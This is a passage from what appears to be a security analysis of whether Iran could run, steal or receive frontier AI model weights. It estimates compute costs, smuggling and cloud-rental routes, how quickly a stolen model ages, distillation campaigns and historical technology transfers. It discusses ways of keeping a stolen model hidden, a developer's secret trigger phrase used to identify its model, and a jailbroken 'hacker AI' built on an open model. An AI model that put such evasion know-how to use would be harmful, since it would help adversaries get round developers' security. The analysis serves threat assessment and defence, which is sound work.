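In practice, a model needs more memory than the size of its file. Kimi K3's file is 1,561 GB, and Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3* gives the documented minimum as 32 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which together have about 1.6 times that much memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight of the newer Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X chips, which have about 1.5 times as much memory as the file size. By the same ratios, a 2 TB model would need three H200 servers. Compression could reduce that to two. Kimi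 K3 stores most of its weights in about half a byte each, and a 2 TB model that uses a whole byte per weight would shrink to about 1 TB in that format, with some loss of quality.

For an eight-chip H200 server, the table uses a starting price of about €274,000, from Supermicro's *SYS-821GE-TNHR 8U Rackmount X13 DP GPU SuperServer*, and a maximum power draw of 10.2 kW, from NVIDIA's *DGX H200*. One column triples the cost because The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* (2025) reports that Iranian buyers have paid three times the world price for Nvidia chips.

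| What Iran runs | Servers | Chips | List price | At three times the price | Power, without cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, tight fit | 2 | 16 | €0.5 million | €1.6 million | 20 kW |
| One copy, with room to work | 3 | 24 | €0.8 million | €2.5 million | 31 kW |
| A service for many users | 8 | 64 | €2.2 million | €6.6 million | 82 kW |
| A hundred separate copies | 300 | 2,400 | €82 million | €246 million | 3,060 kW |

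The third row follows Moonshot's advice, reported in GMI Cloud's *Kimi K3*, to use at least 64 chips for a commercial service. Serving thousands of people at once would probably take several times that many, particularly with H200s.

One copy would still be useful to a hacking team. At an illustrative 300 tokens a second, it would produce about 26 million tokens a day. Split among 60 people, the size of the APT35 unit whose files leaked, that is about 430,000 tokens each, far more than anyone could read. A single copy could therefore advise a whole unit and write its code, but it could not run hundreds of break-ins at once, because AI agents use tokens much faster than people do.

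A state could easily afford any of the options in the first three rows. It could even run a model without accelerator chips, because the Supermicro server takes up to 8 TB of ordinary memory. The model would probably produce a few words a second at best. Chip controls can therefore make a stolen model slow and expensive to run, but not unusable.

### Chips, official promises and electricity

Iran has some of the chips it would need to use a stolen model. In October 2025 Amirkabir University of Technology claimed in *The High Performance Computing Research Center (HPCRC)* (2025) that the centre was the country's only public provider of Nvidia H200s. The university was advertising its services and didn't say how many it had, but its claim to be the only provider suggests that such chips are scarce. The military or private companies may own others.

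Other universities have much less. The University of Qom's High Performance and Cloud Computing Center lists two Nvidia A40s, and holding a 2 TB model would take more than 40. NHPCC, a national computing centre in Isfahan, has a cluster of 84 machines with more than 20 TB of ordinary memory in total, but they are connected by a gigabit network, whereas Stanford's H200 server has four links of 400 gigabits a second each. A model split across several machines has to pass data between them for every token, so it would run very slowly on the Isfahan cluster.

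Officials have promised much more, and the dates have slipped. Recorded Future found that Iranian media had promised the first data centre for AI chips by early 2025. In February 2025 an official promised three by June, in Tehran, on Kish Island and elsewhere, according to *Iran to Launch 3 GPU Farms to Develop AI*, a report by the Iranian news agency ANA. By August, Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science, was claiming that the government had bought the equipment and would open a national centre by late September, according to Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*. Nobody outside the government seems to have confirmed that it opened.

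According to CISTC's *VP* (2025), a notice from a government science body, Afshin also claimed that the office had spent a significant part of its budget for the Iranian year ending in March 2025 on AI chips. The sums are small for the region. The National reports that Iran set aside $115 million after early talk of $20 billion, and Recorded Future's breakdown shows that $100 million of this was for loans. The full $115 million would not pay for the last row of the table at Iranian prices, though it would cover the first row about sixty times.

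Power cuts matter less for running a stolen model than for Iran's wider AI ambitions. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told The National that Iran lacks the stable supply, modern grid and cooling that large data centres need. This is a serious obstacle to training a frontier model, since a cluster of 100,000 H200s would draw well over 100 megawatts. But three servers running a stolen model would use less electricity than one rapid charger for electric cars, and a diesel generator could power them through a blackout.

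### How the chips could arrive

Soliman also said that Iran can smuggle "small batches of legacy chips" but will never match Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which buy the newest chips directly from the US. He was describing a national AI industry, but a small batch is enough to run a stolen model.

The best-documented smuggling into Iran involves other equipment. In June 2026 US agents arrested Jamshid Ghomi, who runs a computer networking company in Tehran. According to IRS's *CEO of Iran tech company arrested on federal charge* (2026), Ghomi arranged the smuggling of more than 250 tonnes of networking equipment through Dubai between 2014 and 2018, and the company's customers included Iran's defence ministry. Two eight-chip servers weigh about a quarter of a tonne, roughly a thousandth of that amount. The charge is unproven, but if it is true, smugglers moved far more than a thief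 would need, and did so for years before anyone was arrested. The same trade could supply the fast network equipment that links servers.

A few days earlier, the US had sanctioned a network that impersonated American technology companies and sent equipment through Dubai, according to Dawn's *US sanctions Iranian buyers of military technology* (2026). The State Department named spectrum analysers and security detection devices but not AI chips.

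Most documented smuggling of AI chips serves countries other than Iran. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes shipments to China and Russia. The Wire China describes a buyer in a China-bound scheme who agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s for about $160 million. Sixteen chips would be about 0.2% of that order, so a small diversion from such a scheme could equip Iran without a separate smuggling operation.

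The war has made it harder to get chips into Iran. CSIS's *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution* says the route through the Emirates is unlikely to last and that Iran will probably turn to Pakistan, the Caspian Sea and direct purchases from China. New routes take time to set up, so a thief who started looking for chips only after the theft would lose months.

### War damage

On 6 April 2026 an airstrike hit the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. State media reported damage to the data centre, which supports Iran's national AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Sharif helped build the platform, and the platform's developers had boasted that it would keep working if Iran lost its internet connection, as Iran International reported in March 2025.

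In an open letter from Sharif University of Technology (2026), the university's president said that the strike had destroyed servers and decades of research data. The letter asked foreign universities to condemn the attack, so the president had reason to stress the damage. Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran's Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026) reports that an economics professor told the Associated Press that all the university's web services were down. Neither account gives the number of AI chips in the building.

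The strike probably removed some of Iran's best computing, and it showed that the US and Israel will bomb a university data centre. A few servers in an ordinary basement would be much harder to find. Recorded Future warns that Iran's internet blackouts leave large gaps in what outsiders know about its AI, so estimates of the chips that survived are mostly guesswork.

### Running the model abroad

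Iran could avoid both the smuggling and the bombs by renting machines in another country. Amazon, Google and Microsoft don't serve Iranian customers, but IranServer's *Buy virtual server and VPS* offers them virtual servers in the European data centres of OVH and Hetzner. Those are ordinary machines, and a team would need a front company to rent 24 H200s, which would cost about $52,000 a month at an assumed $3 per chip per hour.

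The main risk of running the model on rented cloud machines is discovery. A cloud company has its customer's payment details and can shut down the machines, and police can seize them with the weights still on the disks. The developer would then know for certain that someone had stolen its model, and investigators could trace the payments and logins. The front companies in earlier cases left many such traces. Renting for a few weeks would be safer than renting for a year, but it would waste much of the value of having a permanent copy.

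The team would also depend on Iran's internet connection, which the 88-day shutdown in 2026 cut for most users. Servers owned by a friendly government would be less likely to be seized, but Iran would have to trust that government with the model.

### Possession and scale

A team with a usable copy of the weights probably has about a four in five chance of getting the model running in Iran within a few months. This estimate is based mainly on how few chips the job needs and on Amirkabir's H200s. Reports that the university had only a handful of these chips would lower it. Proof that any Iranian organisation runs Kimi K3 on its own machines would raise it to near certainty, since running a stolen model is almost the same job.

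By this estimate, the requirement that Iran be able to use the model cuts the chance of a successful theft by only a fifth, while the need to stay hidden inside the developer cuts it about tenfold. A lack of chips would limit Iran much more if it tried to use the model at scale. Running hundreds of copies in parallel would take thousands of chips, more money than Iran has publicly set aside, and a data centre large enough for an enemy to find. Iran has perhaps a one in ten chance of managing that before the model is out of date.

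### How quickly the copy ages

A stolen model stays as good as it was on the day of the theft while other models, including free ones, improve. In July 2026 Moonshot ranked its own Kimi K3 behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, according to Pipeshift's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3*, which described K3 as close enough for companies to test as a replacement. In December Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable model, K3's successor Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. In October the research group Epoch AI had estimated the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

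These gaps are a reasonable estimate of how long a stolen model would stay better than the models Iran could download for free. A team that can run the stolen model could also run Kimi K3.1 Pro on similar hardware, and vLLM has supported Kimi K3.1 Pro since the day of its release.

If hackers start looking for the weights on the day a model comes out and take 110 days to find and copy the file, as in the earlier example, the model will have lost its lead on general benchmarks by then. Its lead in hacking will last another 70 to 100 days. If the hackers work at the slower speed of the HBO theft, the hacking lead will last at most another 50 days. Getting the model to run would use up some of the remaining time.

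Hackers who were already close to the weights file could start copying the next model as soon as it was ready, or take one the developer had not yet released. Either would give them a much longer lead. A developer that found an intruder near its weights would have reason to worry about its next model as well as its current one.

An older model also stays useful against victims who are slow to patch their software. The flaw that let Iranian hackers into the Albanian government's network had been public for two years, and a model that can find such flaws would still find them long after better models had appeared. Companies that use those better models to fix their own software would be safe from the older model much sooner.

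## Getting a model through Russia, China or other partners

Iran could get a powerful model without breaking into an AI developer. It could download a published model, buy access or files from criminals, use a model that Russia or China runs on its own servers, or receive a copy of weights that either country had stolen. These routes differ mainly in how good the model would be and who could take it away.

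### Downloading a published model

Anyone can use an open-weight model for free, without anyone else's cooperation. The best ones are about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks and six to seven months behind in hacking. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) say such models are helping China catch up with the United States. Iranian companies use them too. Part AI, for example, has published Persian versions of Meta's Llama. There is less evidence that Iran's armed forces and proxies do. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* (2026) says there is growing evidence that both use open-weight models for warfare, repression and propaganda, but the cases it takes from Anthropic's September report involve Claude, a closed model. In one case, the weapons engineers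 in Houthi-held Yemen built offline simulation tools that would keep working if Anthropic cut them off. People who plan for losing access to a closed model have an obvious reason to switch to an open one, and Anthropic would not see them switch.

Because Iran already has this supply, a closed model from anyone else is worth only the months by which it leads the free ones.

### Buying from criminals

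Criminals sell a great deal of access to closed models, but no one has shown that they sell the weights. IT Home's *Hackers sell AI model access on the dark web for as little as 3% of the official price* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article, reports that Google researchers found access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models on sale at discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promise a new login if the developer bans the first one. Iranian hackers could easily find such sellers, since Pioneer Kitten has worked directly with ransomware gangs.

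The developer can monitor and refuse requests made through a stolen login, just as it can with an ordinary account. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence team, also described criminals and state-backed groups breaking into companies' cloud servers and running their own models there. Iran could run a stolen model this way without buying chips, though the hacked company might find the model file.

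A buyer of stolen weights would also have to worry about fraud. Researchers at the Russian security firm Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied the leaked source code of a service that sold supposedly unrestricted "hacker AI", according to Kommersant's *Ordinary neural networks sold on the dark web as "hacker AI" for $60–700* (2026). They found that the service used an open model from Mistral with instructions to act as though it had no limits, and that the advertised tools for scanning networks and generating viruses did not exist. About 200 of the service's more than 4,000 registered users had paid for it.

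Iran could guard against buying a fake by putting the same questions to the file on offer and to the real model through a paid account, then comparing the answers. A seller with a real copy might still struggle to get a high price from Iran. In the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee guesses that a state might pay more than $100 million, but doubts that the weights are worth much when free models are only a couple of months behind. Iran's whole announced AI budget was $115 million.

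The closest thing to a public sale of a stolen model came in September 2026, when someone offered to sell code from Mistral. The company denied that it had been breached again, and *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) found that the code looked a lot like material leaked in May. Such code might help someone run a model if they already had its weights.

### What Russia gives Iran

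Russia and Iran signed an information security agreement in 2021 and a strategic partnership treaty in January 2025. The treaty provides for cooperation between their intelligence services and on information security, but it does not oblige either country to defend the other. In August 2026, officials from the two countries met in Moscow to discuss cybercrime and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the Iranian state media report *Iran, Russia discuss cybersecurity cooperation, protection of critical infrastructure* (Press TV, 2026). Those subjects are defensive, and it is not publicly known whether the two countries also share hacking tools.

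A Russian government plan for 2024 to 2026, which Fox News obtained, gives a better idea of Moscow's priorities. *Russian document reveals sweeping Iran plan spanning nuclear, finance and aviation* (Lachter, 2026) describes alternative payment channels, work at the Bushehr nuclear power station and energy projects. The Jordanian news site Khaberni adds that the 44-page document aims to raise the share of trade settled in Russian and Iranian currencies from 68% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Neither account lists AI among the main areas. But Iran could use the payment channels to pay for a model secretly, without using a bank that the United States can punish.

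Russia has helped Iran more directly during the war. Recorded Future cites a Wall Street Journal report that Russia supplied tactical advice and parts for modified Shahed drones, including communication, navigation and targeting technology. The newspaper also reported that Russia was sharing satellite imagery. According to The Economist, a confidential ten-page proposal offered Iran jam-resistant drones and training to use them. Leaked defence industry documents show that Russia agreed to supply 90 launchers for helicopter-fired guided missiles, according to a Guardian report cited in Raw Story's *New Trump humiliation as leak exposes Russia's secret Iran arms deal* (2026). Fox News' *Secret docs reveal extent of Russia's role in stockpiling Iran's arsenal* (2026) dates the contract to before the war.

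Iran designed the Shahed drone and sold Russia the means to build it. In June 2025 Ukraine shot down a Russian-launched version with an Nvidia AI module and a thermal camera, which let it pick out a target without satellite navigation. Recorded Future thinks Russia may have passed such drones back to Iran but found no public evidence that Iran used them in 2026.

The nearest precedent for supplying Iran with a model is FindFace, a Russian facial recognition system. Recorded Future cites an investigation by Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, which found that the Russian company NtechLab licensed the software to an Iranian start-up in 2019. Two years later a company headed by an IRGC member took over and distributed licences to firms that supply the IRGC, the defence ministry and the MOIS. Facial recognition software contains a trained model, so Russia has, in a sense, already supplied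 Iran's security services with a closed one. But NtechLab owned FindFace and could sell it openly, and the system only recognises faces. Being caught selling a model stolen from an American company would be far more dangerous.

Systema, an investigative unit of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, found in *Кузница кадров* that Russia has also been training Iranian specialists in fields related to the arms industry for nearly four decades. The United States sanctioned several Russian technical universities for this in the late 1990s, but the training continued, which suggests that the threat of sanctions alone would not stop Moscow from sharing a model.

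### Why Russia might share a model, and why it might not

Russia has no frontier model, so it would have to steal one before it could give Iran anything better than the models anyone can download for free. If it did, it would have some reason to share it. A model that helped Iranian hackers would keep American and Israeli defenders busy, while Moscow would give up little and Iran would take the blame. Russia could also trade the model for Iranian help and keep its own copy, whereas every missile it sends is one fewer for use in Ukraine.

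The main objection to Russia giving Iran a model is that Russia could never take the copy back. Iran's hackers have a poor record of keeping secrets, as the APT34 and APT35 leaks showed, and Israel has repeatedly penetrated Iran's security services. A Russian officer would have to assume that Israel might have the model within a year.

That would expose the original theft. Banerjee describes one way a developer could recognise its model, which is to train it to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase and then try the phrase on the suspect copy. A developer that found a match would tighten its security, and Russia might lose its access, so it would be risking future models as well as the current one.

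Giving Iran a stolen model would also risk Russia's relations with Washington. President Trump has insisted that Russia is doing little to help Tehran. The leaked launcher contract already makes that claim awkward, and it would be much harder to maintain if Iran attacked American companies with a model that Russia had stolen from an American company. Russia's relations with Saudi Arabia could suffer too, since the two countries coordinate oil production and the Saudis have reason to fear Iranian hackers after Shamoon.

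Russia could avoid some of these problems by keeping the weights on its own server and letting an Iranian team send questions. It could then read every request, refuse some of them and end the arrangement at any time. It makes similar choices elsewhere, such as sharing satellite pictures with Iran while keeping control of the satellites. The Iranians would have to accept that Russian intelligence was reading their plans, and an Iranian internet shutdown could cut them off. A leaked login might also let the developer test the model with its secret phrase. If Russia had stolen a model and wanted to help Iran with it, hosting it seems about three times as likely as handing over the file.

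### What China gives Iran

China and Iran signed a 25-year cooperation agreement in 2021 but have not published the text. In May 2025 their information technology ministers promised to expand cooperation in communications and AI, according to Recorded Future. In July 2026 Russia, China and more than 25 other countries agreed to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Sputnik Iran's *Russia, China and more than 25 other countries sign an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its large membership makes it suitable for promoting published models but not for passing on secret ones.

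China's documented transfers to Iran are mostly for surveillance. Recorded Future lists equipment from Huawei and ZTE that inspects internet traffic, and cameras from Hikvision and Tiandy, and says Iran often obtained the equipment through front companies. During the war, the IRGC may also have used satellite images in which MizarVision, a Chinese AI company, had labelled military sites in the Gulf. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation made that claim, and Recorded Future treats it as a possibility. If it is right, Iran used the output of a Chinese AI system without having the system itself.

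Chinese companies that supply Iran risk losing their American suppliers, as ZTE did. In 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to sending American equipment to Iran and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. In 2018, after it broke the terms of the settlement, the United States banned American firms from supplying it, and ZTE had to stop most of its business until the ban was lifted. An AI company that depends on Nvidia chips would be just as vulnerable to such a ban.

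### Why China has less reason to share

China is better able than Russia to steal a frontier model and has more to lose by passing one to Iran. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) notes that in January 2026 the United States began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese buyers case by case instead of presuming denial. It had also suspended, until November 2026, a rule extending its trade restrictions to subsidiaries of companies already under them. Washington could quickly reverse such concessions if it found a stolen American model in Iran.

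China also trades far more with the Gulf states than with Iran, and Iran attacked several of them with missiles and drones in 2026. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates probably would not want China to give Iran better hacking tools.

Iran has little to offer in return for a model. China was already buying most of Iran's exported oil at a discount before the war. China would benefit somewhat from keeping the United States occupied and from seeing how a model performs in real attacks, but Chinese companies already help Iran by publishing their best work. Handing over stolen weights would put Iran only a few months ahead of what those companies publish, and would do far more harm to China's diplomatic relations.

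China also has reason to distrust Iranian hackers, since APT34 has spied on it. Iran might use a better hacking model against Chinese ministries.

This concern is stronger for the newest models. Mehta reports that US officials revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break certain encryption standards that protect financial systems and sensitive government information. A partner that stole such a model would probably treat it like its other code-breaking methods, which governments guard closely even from allies. Sharing it would let Iran read messages the partner was secretly reading, and perhaps some of the partner's own.

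A Chinese company could sell an Iranian university or front company access to its own closed models, much as others sold cameras. The company, and presumably the Chinese state, could see the customer's requests. The models would still be somewhat behind the best American ones, so Iran would gain little over running Kimi K3.1 Pro itself, apart from saving on chips.

### Copying a model's abilities

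The best-documented way of copying American models is distillation, which reproduces their abilities by training another model on their answers, without taking the weights. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that one common use of distillation today is to create training data, which differs somewhat from the technique that Google researchers introduced in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Many researchers do this legitimately, but developers object when someone uses their models to build a competitor.

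In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI as having distilled US models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes billions of tokens taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies used resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide their location. The agencies think the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

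Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, and neither GPT-5 nor Sonnet 4.5 was available until the second half of that year. The agencies may have combined several separate campaigns in one description. The broad accusation is better supported because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each described such activity on their own systems in February 2026.

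Anthropic's figures show how different this is from stealing a file. Just Security reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 per account. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens and a token takes about four bytes, the total was:

16 million × 2,000 × 4 bytes ≈ 130 GB

That is about a fifteenth of a 2 TB model, and all of it left the company in answers to customers. The copiers had to hide who they were, but they did not have to enter Anthropic's network, find the weights or get past an egress limit. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it within hours.

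According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot then published K3, so anyone in Iran can download it for free and get some of the Claude model's abilities. Just Security adds that this kind of training, called distillation, can weaken a model's safeguards, and that the original developer's controls do not automatically carry over to the copy.

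An Iranian company could also do this itself on a small scale, by training a downloaded model further on Claude's answers about one subject. Iranian users have already opened Claude accounts by hiding their location. The company would need far fewer chips than it would to train a model from scratch, but it would copy only a narrow skill, and the Chinese companies have already done the general work.

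The United States is trying to stop the practice. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 promised action against the foreign groups responsible, and a House committee had unanimously passed a bill on model theft the day before. If these measures work, Chinese open-weight models may improve more slowly. A stolen closed model would then keep its lead over them for longer, and both Iran and a potential seller would have more reason to want one.

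### What earlier suppliers gave and kept back

Iran has bought sensitive technology from foreign suppliers before, and the terms varied with how much each supplier had to lose.

The closest historical parallel to stolen weights is the design of Iran's first centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco and used them in Pakistan's nuclear programme. He later ran a smuggling network that sold the technology abroad. In 1987 the network offered Iran drawings, a sample machine and materials for 2,000 centrifuges. Iran told international inspectors that it had accepted only part of the offer. In the mid-1990s Iran received parts for about 500 machines. One of Khan's associates told Malaysian police that Iran had paid about $3 million in cash for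 two containers of used equipment.

Iran also received drawings of a more advanced centrifuge but says it got none of the parts. Inspectors found a document in Iran on casting uranium metal, and Libya, another customer, got drawings of a warhead. Much of Iran's equipment was worn, and it first announced in 2006 that it had enriched uranium in a working set of centrifuges.

In 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium on Iranian equipment, and later analysis matched most of them to Pakistan. The equipment thus revealed its supplier, and a model's answers might do the same. Iran took nearly two decades to make the centrifuge designs work, but a team with a copy of a model's weights could probably run the model within months.

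North Korea held back less, because it needed the money and had almost no trade with the West to lose. During the Iran–Iraq war it sold Iran around 100 copies of the Soviet Scud missile in an arms deal worth about $500 million. It later helped Iran make its own missiles and sold it the longer-range Nodong, which became Iran's Shahab-3. There is no good public evidence that it sold Iran a nuclear warhead.

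Russia has been more careful. It built Iran's Bushehr reactor, supplies the fuel and takes the used fuel back, but in 1995 it dropped a plan to sell Iran a centrifuge plant after American objections. Iran could therefore have nuclear electricity while depending on Russia for the fuel, much like being allowed to use a model on someone else's server. Press TV's *Iran, Russia push ahead with $25 billion nuclear plant, trade corridor* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador announced a further $25 billion of nuclear cooperation in June 2026. Dubrovsky's *Russia And Iran Expand Nuclear Cooperation As International Oversight Weakens* also describes power plants, fuel supplies and broader technological cooperation.

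Russia also delayed delivery of the S-300, an air defence system that Iran ordered in 2007 for about $800 million. Moscow suspended the sale in 2010 after new UN sanctions, Iran sued for $4 billion, and the missiles arrived only in 2016.

| Supplier | What Iran got | Price | What the supplier kept back or delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan network, 1987 to mid-1990s | Centrifuge drawings, parts for about 500 machines | About $3 million for one shipment | Parts for the advanced centrifuge |
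| North Korea, from 1987 | Missiles, then help in making them | About $500 million for the first large deal | Nuclear warheads, as far as is known |
| Russia, Bushehr | A working reactor and its fuel | $25 billion for the latest agreement | Centrifuges |
| Russia, S-300 | Air defence missiles | About $800 million | Delivery, for nine years |
| Russia, FindFace, from 2019 | Licences for facial recognition software | Not public | Not public |
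| Russia, 2026 | Drone parts, images and advice | Not public | Not clear |

Of these suppliers, North Korea seems the most likely to sell a stolen model outright. The FBI blamed its hackers for taking about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, so they can break into companies that guard something valuable. North Korea would be selling for cash and has few diplomatic ties to protect. But stealing cryptocurrency pays more than Iran could offer and doesn't require months of copying.

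The Khan case also shows that a sale can happen without government approval. Pakistan has denied authorising his network. A Russian or Chinese contractor who had helped steal a model could keep a copy and offer it privately, so Iran would need to persuade only the contractor.

### No public case of stolen weights passing between states

There is no public evidence that any state has given another state stolen weights from a closed model, and no confirmed public case of a state stealing a frontier developer's weights. The leaks RAND counted in 2023 and 2024 do not seem to have been break-ins.

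The lack of public evidence for such a transfer is only moderately reassuring, because a successful secret one would leave little for outsiders to find. Thieves and buyers would both want to keep it quiet, and the developer might not know that its model had been stolen. But governments have leaked or announced many details of Russian help to Iran, including the number of missile launchers. American officials also publicised distillation, which is less serious than theft. They would have had strong reasons to publicise a stolen model in Iran too, unless doing so would reveal how they knew.

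### Rough odds for each route

A partner would have to steal a model before passing it on:

chance of a handover in a year = chance that the partner steals a frontier model × chance that it gives Iran a copy

China might have a one in ten chance of stealing the weights of a current frontier model in a given year. The figure could be higher because the leading developers' security is at or below RAND's level 3, or lower because there is no known case of such a theft. Russia's chance is perhaps one in thirty, because it has skilled hackers but fewer chips to make the theft worthwhile. If China gave Iran a copy of a stolen model one time in a hundred and Russia did so one time in twenty, Iran's yearly chance of getting one would be one in 1,000 through China and one in 600 through Russia, or about one in 375 combined. All four inputs are guesses, and Russia's one in twenty is the least certain.

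| Route | What Iran would have | Who could cut it off | Rough chance in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download a published model | Weights a few months behind the frontier | Nobody | Already available |
| Buy stolen logins | Access to a closed American model | The developer | Very likely |
| Use a partner's own closed model | Access, probably also behind the frontier | The partner | About one in three |
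| Use a stolen model on a partner's server | Access to a frontier model without its safeguards | The partner | About one in 125 |
| Receive stolen weights from Russia or China | Its own copy of a frontier model | Nobody | About one in 375 |
| Buy stolen weights from North Korea or a broker | Its own copy, if genuine | Nobody | One in 1,000 or less |

Any copy Iran received would probably be old, because a partner would want to use a stolen model itself first and would have less reason to withhold it as it aged. After six months, the partner would risk little by sharing it, since the developer would have moved on to newer models and free models would have nearly caught up. But by then Iran could download one of those free models instead.
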